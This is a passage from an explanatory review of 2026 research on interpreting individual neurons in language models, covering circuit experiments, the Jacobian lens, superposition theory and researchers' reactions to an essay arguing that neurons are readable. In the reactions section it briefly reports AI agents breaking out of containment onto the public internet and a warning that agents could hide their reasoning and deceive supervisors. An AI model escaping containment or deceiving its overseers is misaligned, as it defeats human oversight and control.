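Much of the earlier gap arose because researchers had treated an MLP layer's outputs as its neurons. An MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector and adds up the results, which gives 4,096 output numbers for the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits had compared SAE features with these output numbers, each of which is a sum over all the neurons in the layer.

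A layer with two neurons and two output numbers shows why this matters. Suppose neuron A has the output vector (1, 1) and neuron B has (1, −1). At an activation of 3, A alone produces the output (3, 3) and B alone produces (3, −3). Each output number depends on both neurons, so a researcher who wants to keep A's contribution has to keep both numbers, which also keeps B's contribution. A circuit that needs one neuron can therefore need two output numbers, and in a real layer it may need thousands.

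When Arora and colleagues measured activations instead of outputs, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They suspect this is because the activation function and the multiplication inside each neuron apply to one neuron at a time, which pushes training to line up meaningful quantities with single neurons. No similar step acts on the output numbers individually.

Some of the evidence against neurons therefore came from tests that didn't measure neurons. But Bricken and colleagues used real activations in 2023, so Jermyn's median score of zero for the neurons of their small transformer still stands.

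A better way of choosing neurons closed the smaller gap that remained. The researchers had first used integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and calculates how quickly the verb scores change at each step. The results can be noisy in deep models. They switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that are exact for the given input.

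RelP also splits the credit when two numbers multiply. In the earlier example, a neuron's gate and up value produced an activation of 5.7, and each seemed responsible for all of it. RelP assigns half to each, so the shares add up to the real activation. RelP's approximations can't have inflated the final scores, because Arora and colleagues used them only to choose neurons and then tested the circuits on the original model.

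The result held when they chose neurons from single sentences instead of matched pairs, which matters because most behaviour doesn't come in pairs. They also found supporting evidence in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

Still, the 200 neurons aren't enough on their own. The researchers set only MLP neurons to their averages, so attention kept working normally, and attention has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular to the place where the verb comes next. A person could read a list of 200 neurons, but there are far too many connections to read. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent.

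The result also depends on which tool neurons are compared with. Arora and colleagues compared them with SAEs, while Shabalin and Piotrowski found that small sets of neurons explained less than one good collection of transcoders. So neurons match SAEs, the most common tool, on this task but may not match the best one.

This is strong support for Cammarata's advice to study networks directly, and it came from people who were not trying to defend his essay. It is much weaker evidence about how many jobs a neuron has, because a neuron with five unrelated jobs could still belong to a small grammar circuit if one of them was to signal a plural subject.

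### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues at Transluce then looked for a known circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to trace how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

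They needed labels for the neurons, which Transluce already had. In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce had a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron in the chat model. They trained a second model to predict a neuron's activations from a description, and kept the description that gave the best predictions. OpenAI used the same basic method in 2023, but with fewer descriptions per neuron and no model trained specifically to score them.

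For the Dallas question, 257 neurons contributed substantially to the model's top answers. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups in Anthropic's study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some neurons fit their groups only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group mainly responded to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group had to do with words that end in "un".

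The team tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looking at the model's answer. This changed the top answer in the expected way for every group except "state", one of the six. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

On 50 questions of this type, the researchers varied the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital. If the neuron were an arbitrary mixture, it would be odd for it to have the same sensible effect on so many questions.

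The researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the tidy diagram isn't evidence that the other 234 are as easy to read. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and say the field needs better descriptions and better ways to group neurons. They don't estimate what share of neurons has one job, so Cammarata's figure of 90 percent needs other evidence.

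### Reading a neuron by its effect

Descriptions like Transluce's are based on the text that activates a neuron. In a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

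Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the experiment behind the lens. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer while the model reads some text, and records how the final layer changes. Repeating this over many passages and positions gives a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that describes the average response to every possible nudge. The researcher then converts the change in the final layer into a change in the score of each word the model might write next.

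A neuron is easy to study this way because it always nudges the residual stream in the same direction. If *w* is the output vector of a neuron in layer *l*, its effect on the score of every token is roughly

*s* = *U Jₗ w*

for each unit of activation. *Jₗ* is the average response of the final layer, and *U* is the part of the model that turns the final layer into scores. Leaving out *Jₗ* would amount to assuming that later layers pass the neuron's vector on unchanged. That may be nearly true of a neuron close to the end of the model but is a poor assumption for an early one.

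The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel is number 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so anyone who uses the lens has to keep track of the activation's sign. Suppose the lens gives "John" a score of −2 for this neuron's vector. An activation of −3 then changes the score of "John" by −3 × −2 = +6, although the −2 on its own looks like suppression.

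Transluce's description of this neuron doesn't mention "John". Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons by reading descriptions from the same collection, so they could easily have passed over neurons whose effect was clear but whose description was not. Some of the 234 neurons they set aside may be more readable than they looked.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), Anthropic researchers writing in *Circuits Updates*, report that the lens gives every position in the text equal weight, so very noisy results at some positions spoil the average. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, made a separate table for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each one. This mostly meant throwing out the bad clusters. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

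An average can also mislead even without noise. If a neuron raises the score of "bank" by 3 in passages about money and lowers it by 3 in passages about rivers, and both are equally common, the lens shows no effect. So it matters that Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap used these methods to revisit three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons. The best known is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap didn't dispute this, but they measured how often a neuron *contributes* two unrelated concepts at the same time, and found that this happened in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

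The two questions can have different answers, as the "John" neuron shows. A neuron active on both citations and Korean text might likewise promote something the two have in common. It would count against Shone and Dunlap's finding only if its vector promoted, say, Korean words and journal names together, so that every Korean sentence made the model slightly more likely to cite a paper.

This is probably the best outside evidence for Cammarata's view that arbitrary mixtures are rare. If the Dallas circuit is typical, a rate of 1 percent means that only two or three of its 257 neurons would contribute an unrelated concept. His own figure for neurons that weren't arbitrary mixtures is similar, about 97 percent. But he judged poles, while Shone and Dunlap sampled cases in which a neuron contributed to an output, so the similarity doesn't necessarily confirm either figure. For instance, if their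 cases came from ordinary text, few would involve neurons for rare subjects, which the theory of superposition predicts will be the most mixed.

A deeper limit is that the J-lens is designed to pick out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues, who designed it, argue that these concepts sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A neuron might promote "John" and also send later layers a signal about sentence structure that never corresponds to any word, and the lens would show only the name. So a low rate of double contributions is good evidence about meanings the model could express, but weaker evidence about everything else a neuron does.

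Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They were testing the objection that representations change from one layer to the next. If a direction that stands for "France" in layer 10 stood for something else in layer 20, every layer would need its own dictionary, and a researcher couldn't follow a concept through the network. They moved a neuron's output to a different layer to see its effect there. If the neuron still promotes the same words, the two layers use the same code.

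This makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and whatever an early layer writes there stays until a later one cancels it. The finding lets anyone tracing circuits compare neurons many layers apart. But "most layers" means it may not hold in every layer. The early layers are the first place to check for exceptions, because an earlier refinement of the J-lens, called the R-lens, was designed to make its readings more faithful there.

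Cammarata's summary doesn't rely on a shared code of this kind, but his preferred method needs something similar, because it is hard to "watch data flow through" a network, as he recommends, if the data's meaning changes at every step.

### Where does a fact live?

The last objection was that a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this when they found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 6 points, and 20 neurons each contribute half a point to that lead. Switching off one neuron leaves a lead of 5.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher would have to switch off 13 to change it, and one who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. That may be why Huang and colleagues saw no effect when they swapped the activations of single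 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The Dallas experiment is compatible with these results, even though one neuron was enough to change most of the answers. That neuron affected what kind of answer the model gave. When the model said "Texas" instead of "Austin", it stopped one step early, but the capital of Texas was still stored in it. A single neuron can apparently control the kind of answer even if the fact itself depends on many others.

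The finding favours Cammarata's argument because the neurons involved in a fact generally stood for concepts related to it. A fact about the fourth Gospel may depend on several neurons, but a person can still interpret them if they stand for the Bible, authors and the name "John".

However, "related" is a loose criterion. A question about the Gospel will activate many neurons for religious subjects, whether or not they help produce the answer. The right comparison is with neurons that are active on the same question but don't affect the answer. If those are related to the subject just as often, the result mostly reflects the question's topic and is little evidence of how the model stores the fact.

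Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines whether it is active and its vector determines what it does. The Goodfire paper, published 13 days earlier, has a similar emphasis on function. The support is notable because it came from within Anthropic, which did more than any other company to persuade the field that neurons were the wrong unit.

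### Larger models need more neurons

The least favourable results come from a post by inneratom-ai on 28 November 2026. Goodfire had removed the weakest activations in one model and found that the loss rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai instead allowed each of 23 open models the same 2.9 percent rise and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token. The models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

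In all four families of dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
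| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families differ partly because they cover different ranges of size. Some of the rise also comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number needed in each layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

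A person who spent one second on each neuron would need about four hours to go through a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 and more than three days, without sleep, in the largest. AI agents can read faster and reuse descriptions, but the increase is still a problem for anyone who hopes that larger networks will be easier to interpret.

Goodfire seems to have been fortunate in its choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has to keep 12 percent of its active neurons, or about 22,000 per token, including those in the always-active shared expert. That is fewer than the smallest Qwen3 model in the table needs, even though Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more than 50 times as many parameters. Its router, which dense models lack, leaves most of its neurons idle on any given token.

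Transluce's figure of 200 neurons and inneratom-ai's 286,000 come from very different tests. Transluce needed to preserve only one choice, between a singular and a plural verb, in sentences built from templates. It also set the unwanted neurons to their averages, which keeps whatever is common to all the sentences. inneratom-ai set its unwanted neurons to zero and needed to preserve predictions of every kind on ordinary text. Few neurons may decide between "is" and "are" even if many help to determine that a verb comes next, what language it is in and how formal it should be.

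The fixed budget also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. As an invented example, suppose a small model has a loss of 3.5, a large one has a loss of 2.2, and no model could get below 1.7. A 2.9 percent increase adds about 0.10 to the small model's loss and 0.06 to the large one's, so the limit is tighter for the large model. But as a share of the loss that better training could remove, the increase is 6 percent for the small model and 13 percent for the large one, so by that measure the limit is looser for the large model. The trend could therefore be somewhat flatter or steeper under another reasonable rule, but a twentyfold rise is unlikely to disappear.

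These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main job, because inneratom-ai counted neurons but didn't examine what they do. A larger model may use more neurons on each token because it represents more features of the text. The results still count against the practical side of Cammarata's case, because a network can consist of readable parts and still use too many of them at once.

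### Is it the neuron or the router that is selective?

inneratom-ai raised another doubt that applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in their experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. But this is true only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends to their expert.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron that responds to any number will look like a precise detector of years if the router sends its expert only dates, because its strongest activations will all fall on years. To see how much the router contributed in two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness in those two models evidently comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

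This may not matter much for understanding the model, because the router is part of the network and a neuron that only ever receives dates does detect years in practice. It matters more for comparing models. Herbst and colleagues found that expert neurons were less polysemantic than those in dense models, and part of that advantage could come from the router. inneratom-ai had not yet tried the k-means check on the model Goodfire tested, and warned that the result might differ there because that model's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

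This work is very new, and few people have examined it. It was inneratom-ai's first post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. inneratom-ai asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire's staff, but the post had no comments a day later. Its figures for Gemma 3 are at least consistent with one another and with the models' published sizes, and anyone with the hardware can repeat the test.

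inneratom-ai has also promised a labelling study that would test the 90 percent figure itself, but no such study seems to have appeared by early December. It wouldn't have to be large. If about 90 percent of poles have one main job, a random sample of 140 would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points. The harder part will be to fix the cutoff for weak activations, and the rule for what counts as one job, before anyone looks at the neurons.

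## Is superposition still at work elsewhere in the network?

Cammarata's case against superposition is about unrelated features that share a neuron. But features could also share dimensions of the residual stream. There are far fewer of these dimensions than there are neurons, so superposition could be common there even if it is rare among neurons.

### Sixteen neurons for every dimension

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model they trained. It has 12,288 neurons, in four layers of 3,072, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Each neuron writes to the stream along one fixed direction, and at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other. If more than one in sixteen neurons writes something distinct, some of their directions must overlap. Larger models can have more neurons per dimension. Llama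 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, compared with 16 in the small model.

The stream is crowded even before the first layer. The model starts by writing a vector for the current token into it, and the small model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, about 65 for each of the stream's dimensions.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a later neuron that reads one direction also picks up about 3.6 percent of whatever lies along another. If *k* other directions are in use at the same strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the total noise relative to the signal is about √(*k*/768). The noise is about 11 percent as strong as the signal with 10 other directions, 36 percent with 100, and equally strong with 768.

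Packing therefore works only if few directions are in use at once, which seems to conflict with one of inneratom-ai's results. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, but its stream is only a few thousand numbers wide. If all those neurons wrote unrelated things at similar strengths, no later layer could pick out what any one neuron wrote. Presumably many of them write nearly the same thing, or write too weakly for later layers to need them individually. So the number of neurons is only an upper limit on the number of distinct things they write.

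A network can also use more directions than it has dimensions without superposition. Three properties, such as "plural", "capitalized" and "French", need only three dimensions, but alone or in combination they give seven directions. A neuron for capitalized French plurals would write along its own direction, which is the sum of the other three. Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread call this composition and distinguish it from superposition. Composition probably explains some of the crowding, but it is hard to see how thousands of unrelated names could all be combinations of 768 properties.

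Directions may not be the right thing to count. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He optimized the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that models usually use one direction this way, only that they can. Still, it undermines the assumption that each direction stands for one feature.

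### Strong connections that do nothing

Crowding in the residual stream can make unrelated neurons look connected, which makes circuits harder to trace even for someone who understands every neuron. To trace a circuit, a researcher multiplies one neuron's output vector by a later neuron's input weights to see how strongly they are connected. The small model has 9.4 million pairs of one first-layer neuron and one last-layer neuron. If their directions were random, about 600 of these pairs would have a connection at least four times the typical strength.

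In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer. They define these as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and argue that even a perfect list of features would not get rid of them. Anthropic had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features each one linked were never active together.

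Researchers can find those unused connections by checking whether both ends are ever active on the same text. Harmful connections that the model uses are harder to identify, because researchers have to measure whether each one helps or hurts the model's predictions. Anyone following Cammarata's advice to study circuits directly therefore needs to take measurements on real text as well as examine the weights.

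### Why computing is harder than storing

In her post of 27 November 2026, Linsefors claims that superposition occurs in the stream but not among the neurons. She limits this claim to models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity wouldn't need to compress anything. She argues that the stream has a greater need for compression than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

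Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, had worked out how this noise builds up when many small circuits share the neurons of a large network. An active circuit leaks some of its signal into idle circuits through the neurons they share. In the next layer, the idle circuits pass this leak back to the active ones as noise. Without any suppression, the noise grows at each layer by a factor of about

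√(*Td*/*D*)

where *T* is the number of circuits, *d* is the number of neurons each one needs per layer, and *D* is the number of neurons per layer in the large network. If the circuits together need four times as many neurons as the network has, the noise doubles at every layer. An error of 1 percent would reach 64 percent after six layers.

The network can suppress the noise by keeping idle neurons far enough below their thresholds that a small leak doesn't activate them. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's design, this works only if each circuit uses a small share of the neurons and few circuits are active at once. They estimate that the network can then hold at most about

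*T* = *D*²/(*z*²*d*²)

circuits, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, where *z* is the number active at once. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and each circuit needs eight. With separate neurons for every circuit, the layer has room for 384. If five circuits are active at a time, sharing neurons raises the limit to about 5,900. But if 20 are active, the limit is about 370, and sharing gains nothing.

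The number of features a layer can store without computing with them grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square of its width. This is good support for Linsefors's position, because the residual stream mostly stores and carries features, while the neurons compute with them. However, the calculation is for a network without a residual stream and treats the circuits as independent, so its exact numbers shouldn't be applied to a language model.

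### More functions than neurons

Other theoretical work is more favourable to superposition among neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that must compute, for every pair among *m* features, whether both are present. It shows that about *m*^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a small error, as long as few features are present at once. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs, though the omitted factors could raise the number considerably. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives lower bounds for similar tasks, which limit how few neurons any such scheme can use.

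Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that correct accumulating noise. These let a deep network of width *d* imitate one of width about *d*^1.5, which would be about 170,000 for a width of 3,072, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Computation in superposition over many layers is therefore possible in principle.

Linsefors doesn't deny this but thinks error correction probably takes more resources than it's worth. In *Rotations in Superposition*, a later experiment with hand-built circuits, each circuit needed a signal to show whether it was in use, and that signal was spread over six pairs of neurons. Spreading it further would have reduced the noise but broken the rule that no two circuits share more than one neuron. A better design might need fewer resources, so this is evidence about only one scheme.

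One toy model seemed to show that ordinary training finds such schemes, since its 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this result to the network's target outputs, which had accidentally mixed the inputs together. The result disappeared when the mixing was removed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got a more convincing result in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* by training the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared, but when raised to the fourth power, the hundred small errors add up to only 0.01, while the large one is still 1. A network that ignores some features makes a few large errors, and one that packs them all in makes many small ones,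 so the new loss favours packing.

The trained network gave each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, one feature might activate neurons 3, 17 and 42, while another might activate neurons 3, 20 and 31. Both activate neuron 3, so the other neurons are needed to tell them apart. This is the kind of arbitrary sharing that Cammarata says he rarely sees, and training produced it without anyone designing it.

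The experiment had only one hidden layer, however, so noise could not return in a later one. Language models also train on a different loss, which may not favour packing as much. If they widely used such combinations, their neurons should often contribute unrelated concepts together, which Shone and Dunlap found to be rare. The theory shows that computation in superposition is possible, but the evidence from real models so far suggests that most strongly active neurons don't work this way.

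### Counting the working parts

Linsefors's remaining argument comes from the small Goodfire model with 12,288 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues, including Linsefors, split each of its weight matrices into simple pieces. Each piece measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. Their method, VPD, looks for a split in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on any given token and still works when any combination of the others is removed.

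They allowed 38,912 pieces but ended up with only 9,972 live ones, including those in attention. As Linsefors says, the MLP layers must therefore have fewer live pieces than neurons. If the neurons were computing many more functions than their number, one would expect more live pieces than neurons.

The count could easily miss functions, though. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as live only if its average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above one in a million. A piece that is essential to a fact but needed on only one token in two million would not qualify. Such rare facts are the best candidates for superposition.

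VPD can also merge functions that share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where eight pieces would satisfy the pressure to use few. They added a penalty to discourage merging but still saw signs that some pieces performed two unrelated functions. A reader of *Stochastic parameter decomposition*, which describes an earlier version of the method, had objected that that version could never find more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. The new version can find more, but it may not find them all.

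The pieces also leave out part of what the model does. When the researchers switched off pieces that a token supposedly didn't need, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8 to 27 percent of its training, depending on the method. The low count is therefore modest evidence for clean neurons, from a very small model.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors considers an objection to her view, which is that language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. But a model doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact. Suppose it has to remember which of four sports each of 20 athletes plays, with five athletes in each sport. It can do this with four neurons, one for each sport, if each neuron responds to the names of the five athletes who play that sport. The weights then store all 20 facts, and a person can still interpret every neuron.

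The number of weights therefore limits the number of facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to build an MLP that stores *F* facts with a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, the best possible rate. An MLP layer in the small Goodfire model has about 4.7 million weights. If each fact took exactly log₂ *F* weights, the layer could hold about 262,000 facts, or 85 per neuron. The real figure depends on a constant that this calculation leaves out.

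Capacity alone doesn't show whether the facts that share a neuron belong together. The two facts in the "John" neuron, for example, have only their answer in common. Noise from the stream also limits how many names a neuron can respond to. In 768 dimensions, a neuron that responds equally to 100 unrelated names would have a signal of about 1 for a name on its list and a false signal of about 0.36 for a typical name that isn't. With 500 names, the false signal would be about 0.8.

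### What the essay leaves standing

Cammarata's evidence counts against the idea that networks routinely represent unrelated features in the same neuron, but the residual stream could still carry more features than it has dimensions. His evidence may even support this, because the more neurons there are with distinct jobs, the more distinct things they have to write into the same few hundred or few thousand dimensions. Researchers who think neurons mix unrelated features also expect crowding in the residual stream. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe features as packed together among the neurons of a one-layer model, and "more densely" in the stream.

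Researchers may not need a sparse autoencoder to read the residual stream, even if it is crowded. In a standard transformer, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector, the output of every earlier neuron and what attention has added. Researchers who have recorded the neurons' activations already know the neurons' part of this sum and don't have to recover it from the total.

Attention is harder to interpret. Each layer of the small Goodfire model has six attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Each head compresses the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 128 before copying them. If you rotated those 128 numbers and undid the rotation when the head writes its result, the model would behave exactly as before. So the individual numbers aren't natural units to study, though neurons might be.

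Attention heads may not be natural units either. Bushnaq and colleagues found attention computations that made sense only as a combination of pieces from several heads. Goodfire wrote in its *VPD explainer* that attention heads and MLP neurons often don't match clear functional roles. Cammarata has since challenged that claim for neurons, but his audit didn't cover attention. Neither he nor the follow-up paper has shown how much superposition there is in the information that heads copy.

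## How did other researchers respond?

Most of the public reaction came within five days of the essay, more than three weeks before Goodfire published its follow-up measurements. Researchers were therefore judging Cammarata's examples and his preliminary estimates. Some of their objections are now weaker, but others apply equally to the follow-up paper.

### Praise from OpenAI

OpenAI researcher Adam Majmudar wrote on X that Cammarata's finding was the most hopeful discovery in years, according to a report in The Atlantic summarized in 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026). An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was also enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year.

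The timing helps explain the excitement. Over the summer, swarms of AI agents built by leading companies had broken out of containment and caused trouble on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that agents could now hide their reasoning and might deceive the people supervising them. Anyone worried about this had good reason to hope the essay was right, though that isn't evidence that it was. OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire that summer, but its researchers may not have known about the talks.

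The press mostly covered the size of the reaction. The Atlantic headlined its story "The Blog Post That Set the AI World on Fire", and MIT Technology Review wrote of an "explosive claim" that had "upended the AI world". Business Insider presented the essay as a new theory of how AI "thinks". 商傳媒 reported that Cammarata had mainly studied image models. His work on the cat-and-car neuron was on image models, but his 90 percent estimate is for a language model.

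*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay drew wide attention. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, but that he also had a hopeful message for AI safety researchers, who were short of optimism. It is hard to convey both messages under the title "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", because a reader who remembers only the title will miss the qualifications.

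### What Transluce already knew

Researchers at Transluce objected that the point about neurons was already known and had not been enough to explain complex behaviour. They had published their own neuron circuits eleven months before the essay.

They are right that Cammarata was not the first to recommend studying neurons directly. But Transluce had not re-examined the cat-and-car neuron or retrained InceptionV1, and it had no theory of why different things share a neuron. So for people who already knew Transluce's work, the essay's most important new idea was recursive generalization, which is also one of its least tested.

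The complaint that readable neurons had not explained complex behaviour is more serious. The Transluce researchers had a description for every neuron in their Dallas circuit, but they still had to decide which neurons belonged together and what each group did.

Cammarata proposes to overcome this by running experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing the work that took his team months in 2020. Agents could certainly label and test far more neurons than people can. But a language model also wrote Transluce's descriptions, and the difficulty came afterwards, in the grouping. Agents would help most if they could do that too, and if someone could check that their groups were correct and not just plausible.

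### Little more than a hunch?

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies language models, dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. He was not defending sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had done badly in *AxBench*, a paper he co-authored. He had also co-authored the 2023 study that found many errors in GPT-4's best explanations of neurons.

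Cammarata had himself called the essay a working hypothesis, so he and Potts disagreed mainly about its value. In the interview, Cammarata said that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models, and Tigges and colleagues did so on 10 November. "Hunch" is no longer a fair word for the claim that short descriptions can predict when a language model's neurons are active, but it still fits recursive generalization, which depends on selected examples and on Cammarata's own judgement of what counts as related.

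The follow-up paper also did nothing to settle the dispute about the old image model. Chris Olah's opinion would be especially valuable because he found the car circuit with Cammarata in 2019 and later worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*. But neither *Media Monitor* nor 商傳媒 quotes him or any of his co-authors on that paper.

Potts's other complaint, that the problems are no easier, is partly right. Doing without an SAE would save researchers a lot of work and remove one source of error, but they would still have to explain how the neurons produce an answer. By inneratom-ai's measure, the model Goodfire tested needs about 22,000 neurons per token. A 500-token answer would involve about 11 million neuron activations, and researchers would have to work out which of them explain what the model wrote.

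### When every label is correct

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. According to 商傳媒, his reason was that approximating what each neuron does is not the same as understanding how the whole network works. The International Business Times UK reported that, in his view, Cammarata's claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

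A machine with only two parts shows that this gap can exist even when the labels are perfect. The machine starts with a whole number. If the number is even, one part halves it. If the number is odd, the other part triples it and adds one. The machine repeats this process on each result until it reaches 1.

"Halves even numbers" and "triples odd numbers and adds one" are complete and exact labels. From 26, the machine reaches 1 in 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, though someone who knew both labels might have guessed about 14 steps. The labels explain each step after it happens, but the practical way to find the number of steps is to run the machine.

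Each token a language model writes also becomes part of the input for the next. A researcher with a correct label for every neuron might be able to explain each token and still be unable to predict where a long chain of reasoning would end. For the bar detector, correct labels are enough to predict what it does with every possible picture. Language models probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the share of neurons with good labels doesn't show where.

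Real labels are also only approximate, and small errors can add up. Suppose 400 neurons influence whether a model answers yes or no, and each independently pushes the score up or down by about 1 point. One answer will typically lead by about √400 = 20 points. If the labels let a researcher predict each push to within about 0.3 points, and these errors are also independent, the total error will be about 0.3 × √400 = 6 points. The researcher will predict most answers correctly but will often be wrong about close ones.

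If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 0.3 × 400 = 120 points, and the prediction is worthless. This could happen if every description missed the same thing, such as how neurons respond to an unusual format. Goodfire's simulation test can't rule this out, because it replaced only one neuron at a time.

Cammarata conceded part of Nanda's objection when he told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. His method also includes tracing circuits, so it goes beyond a list of labels. His one claim about a whole network is that he feels he mostly understands his retrained image model. Someone could test this by showing him photographs the model has never seen and asking him to predict which ones it will misclassify, and as what.

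Nanda had doubted that full understanding was possible long before the essay. In an interview quoted in a forum post, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He blamed "all kinds of complexities and messiness" and did not think researchers could realistically understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Untangling neurons may remove only one of these complications, which would explain why Cammarata's argument barely changed his mind.

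Nanda's team had already changed its research to match. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, it announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress. By that standard, clean neurons matter if they help someone do a job better than the alternatives. The results so far are mixed. Neurons matched SAE features in Transluce's grammar circuits, but usually did worse than trained classifiers when Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text.

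### 90 percent and 0.01 percent

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. He added that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton and Cammarata can't be counting the same thing, though Hilton's figure appears to contradict Cammarata's 90 percent.

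*Media Monitor* gives Hilton's figure without a calculation. By understanding a neuron, he probably means something much stricter than having a useful description of it. In Qwen3-32B, for example, 0.01 percent of the poles would be about 330, and agents can describe that many quickly. ARC's research suggests what his stricter standard might be.

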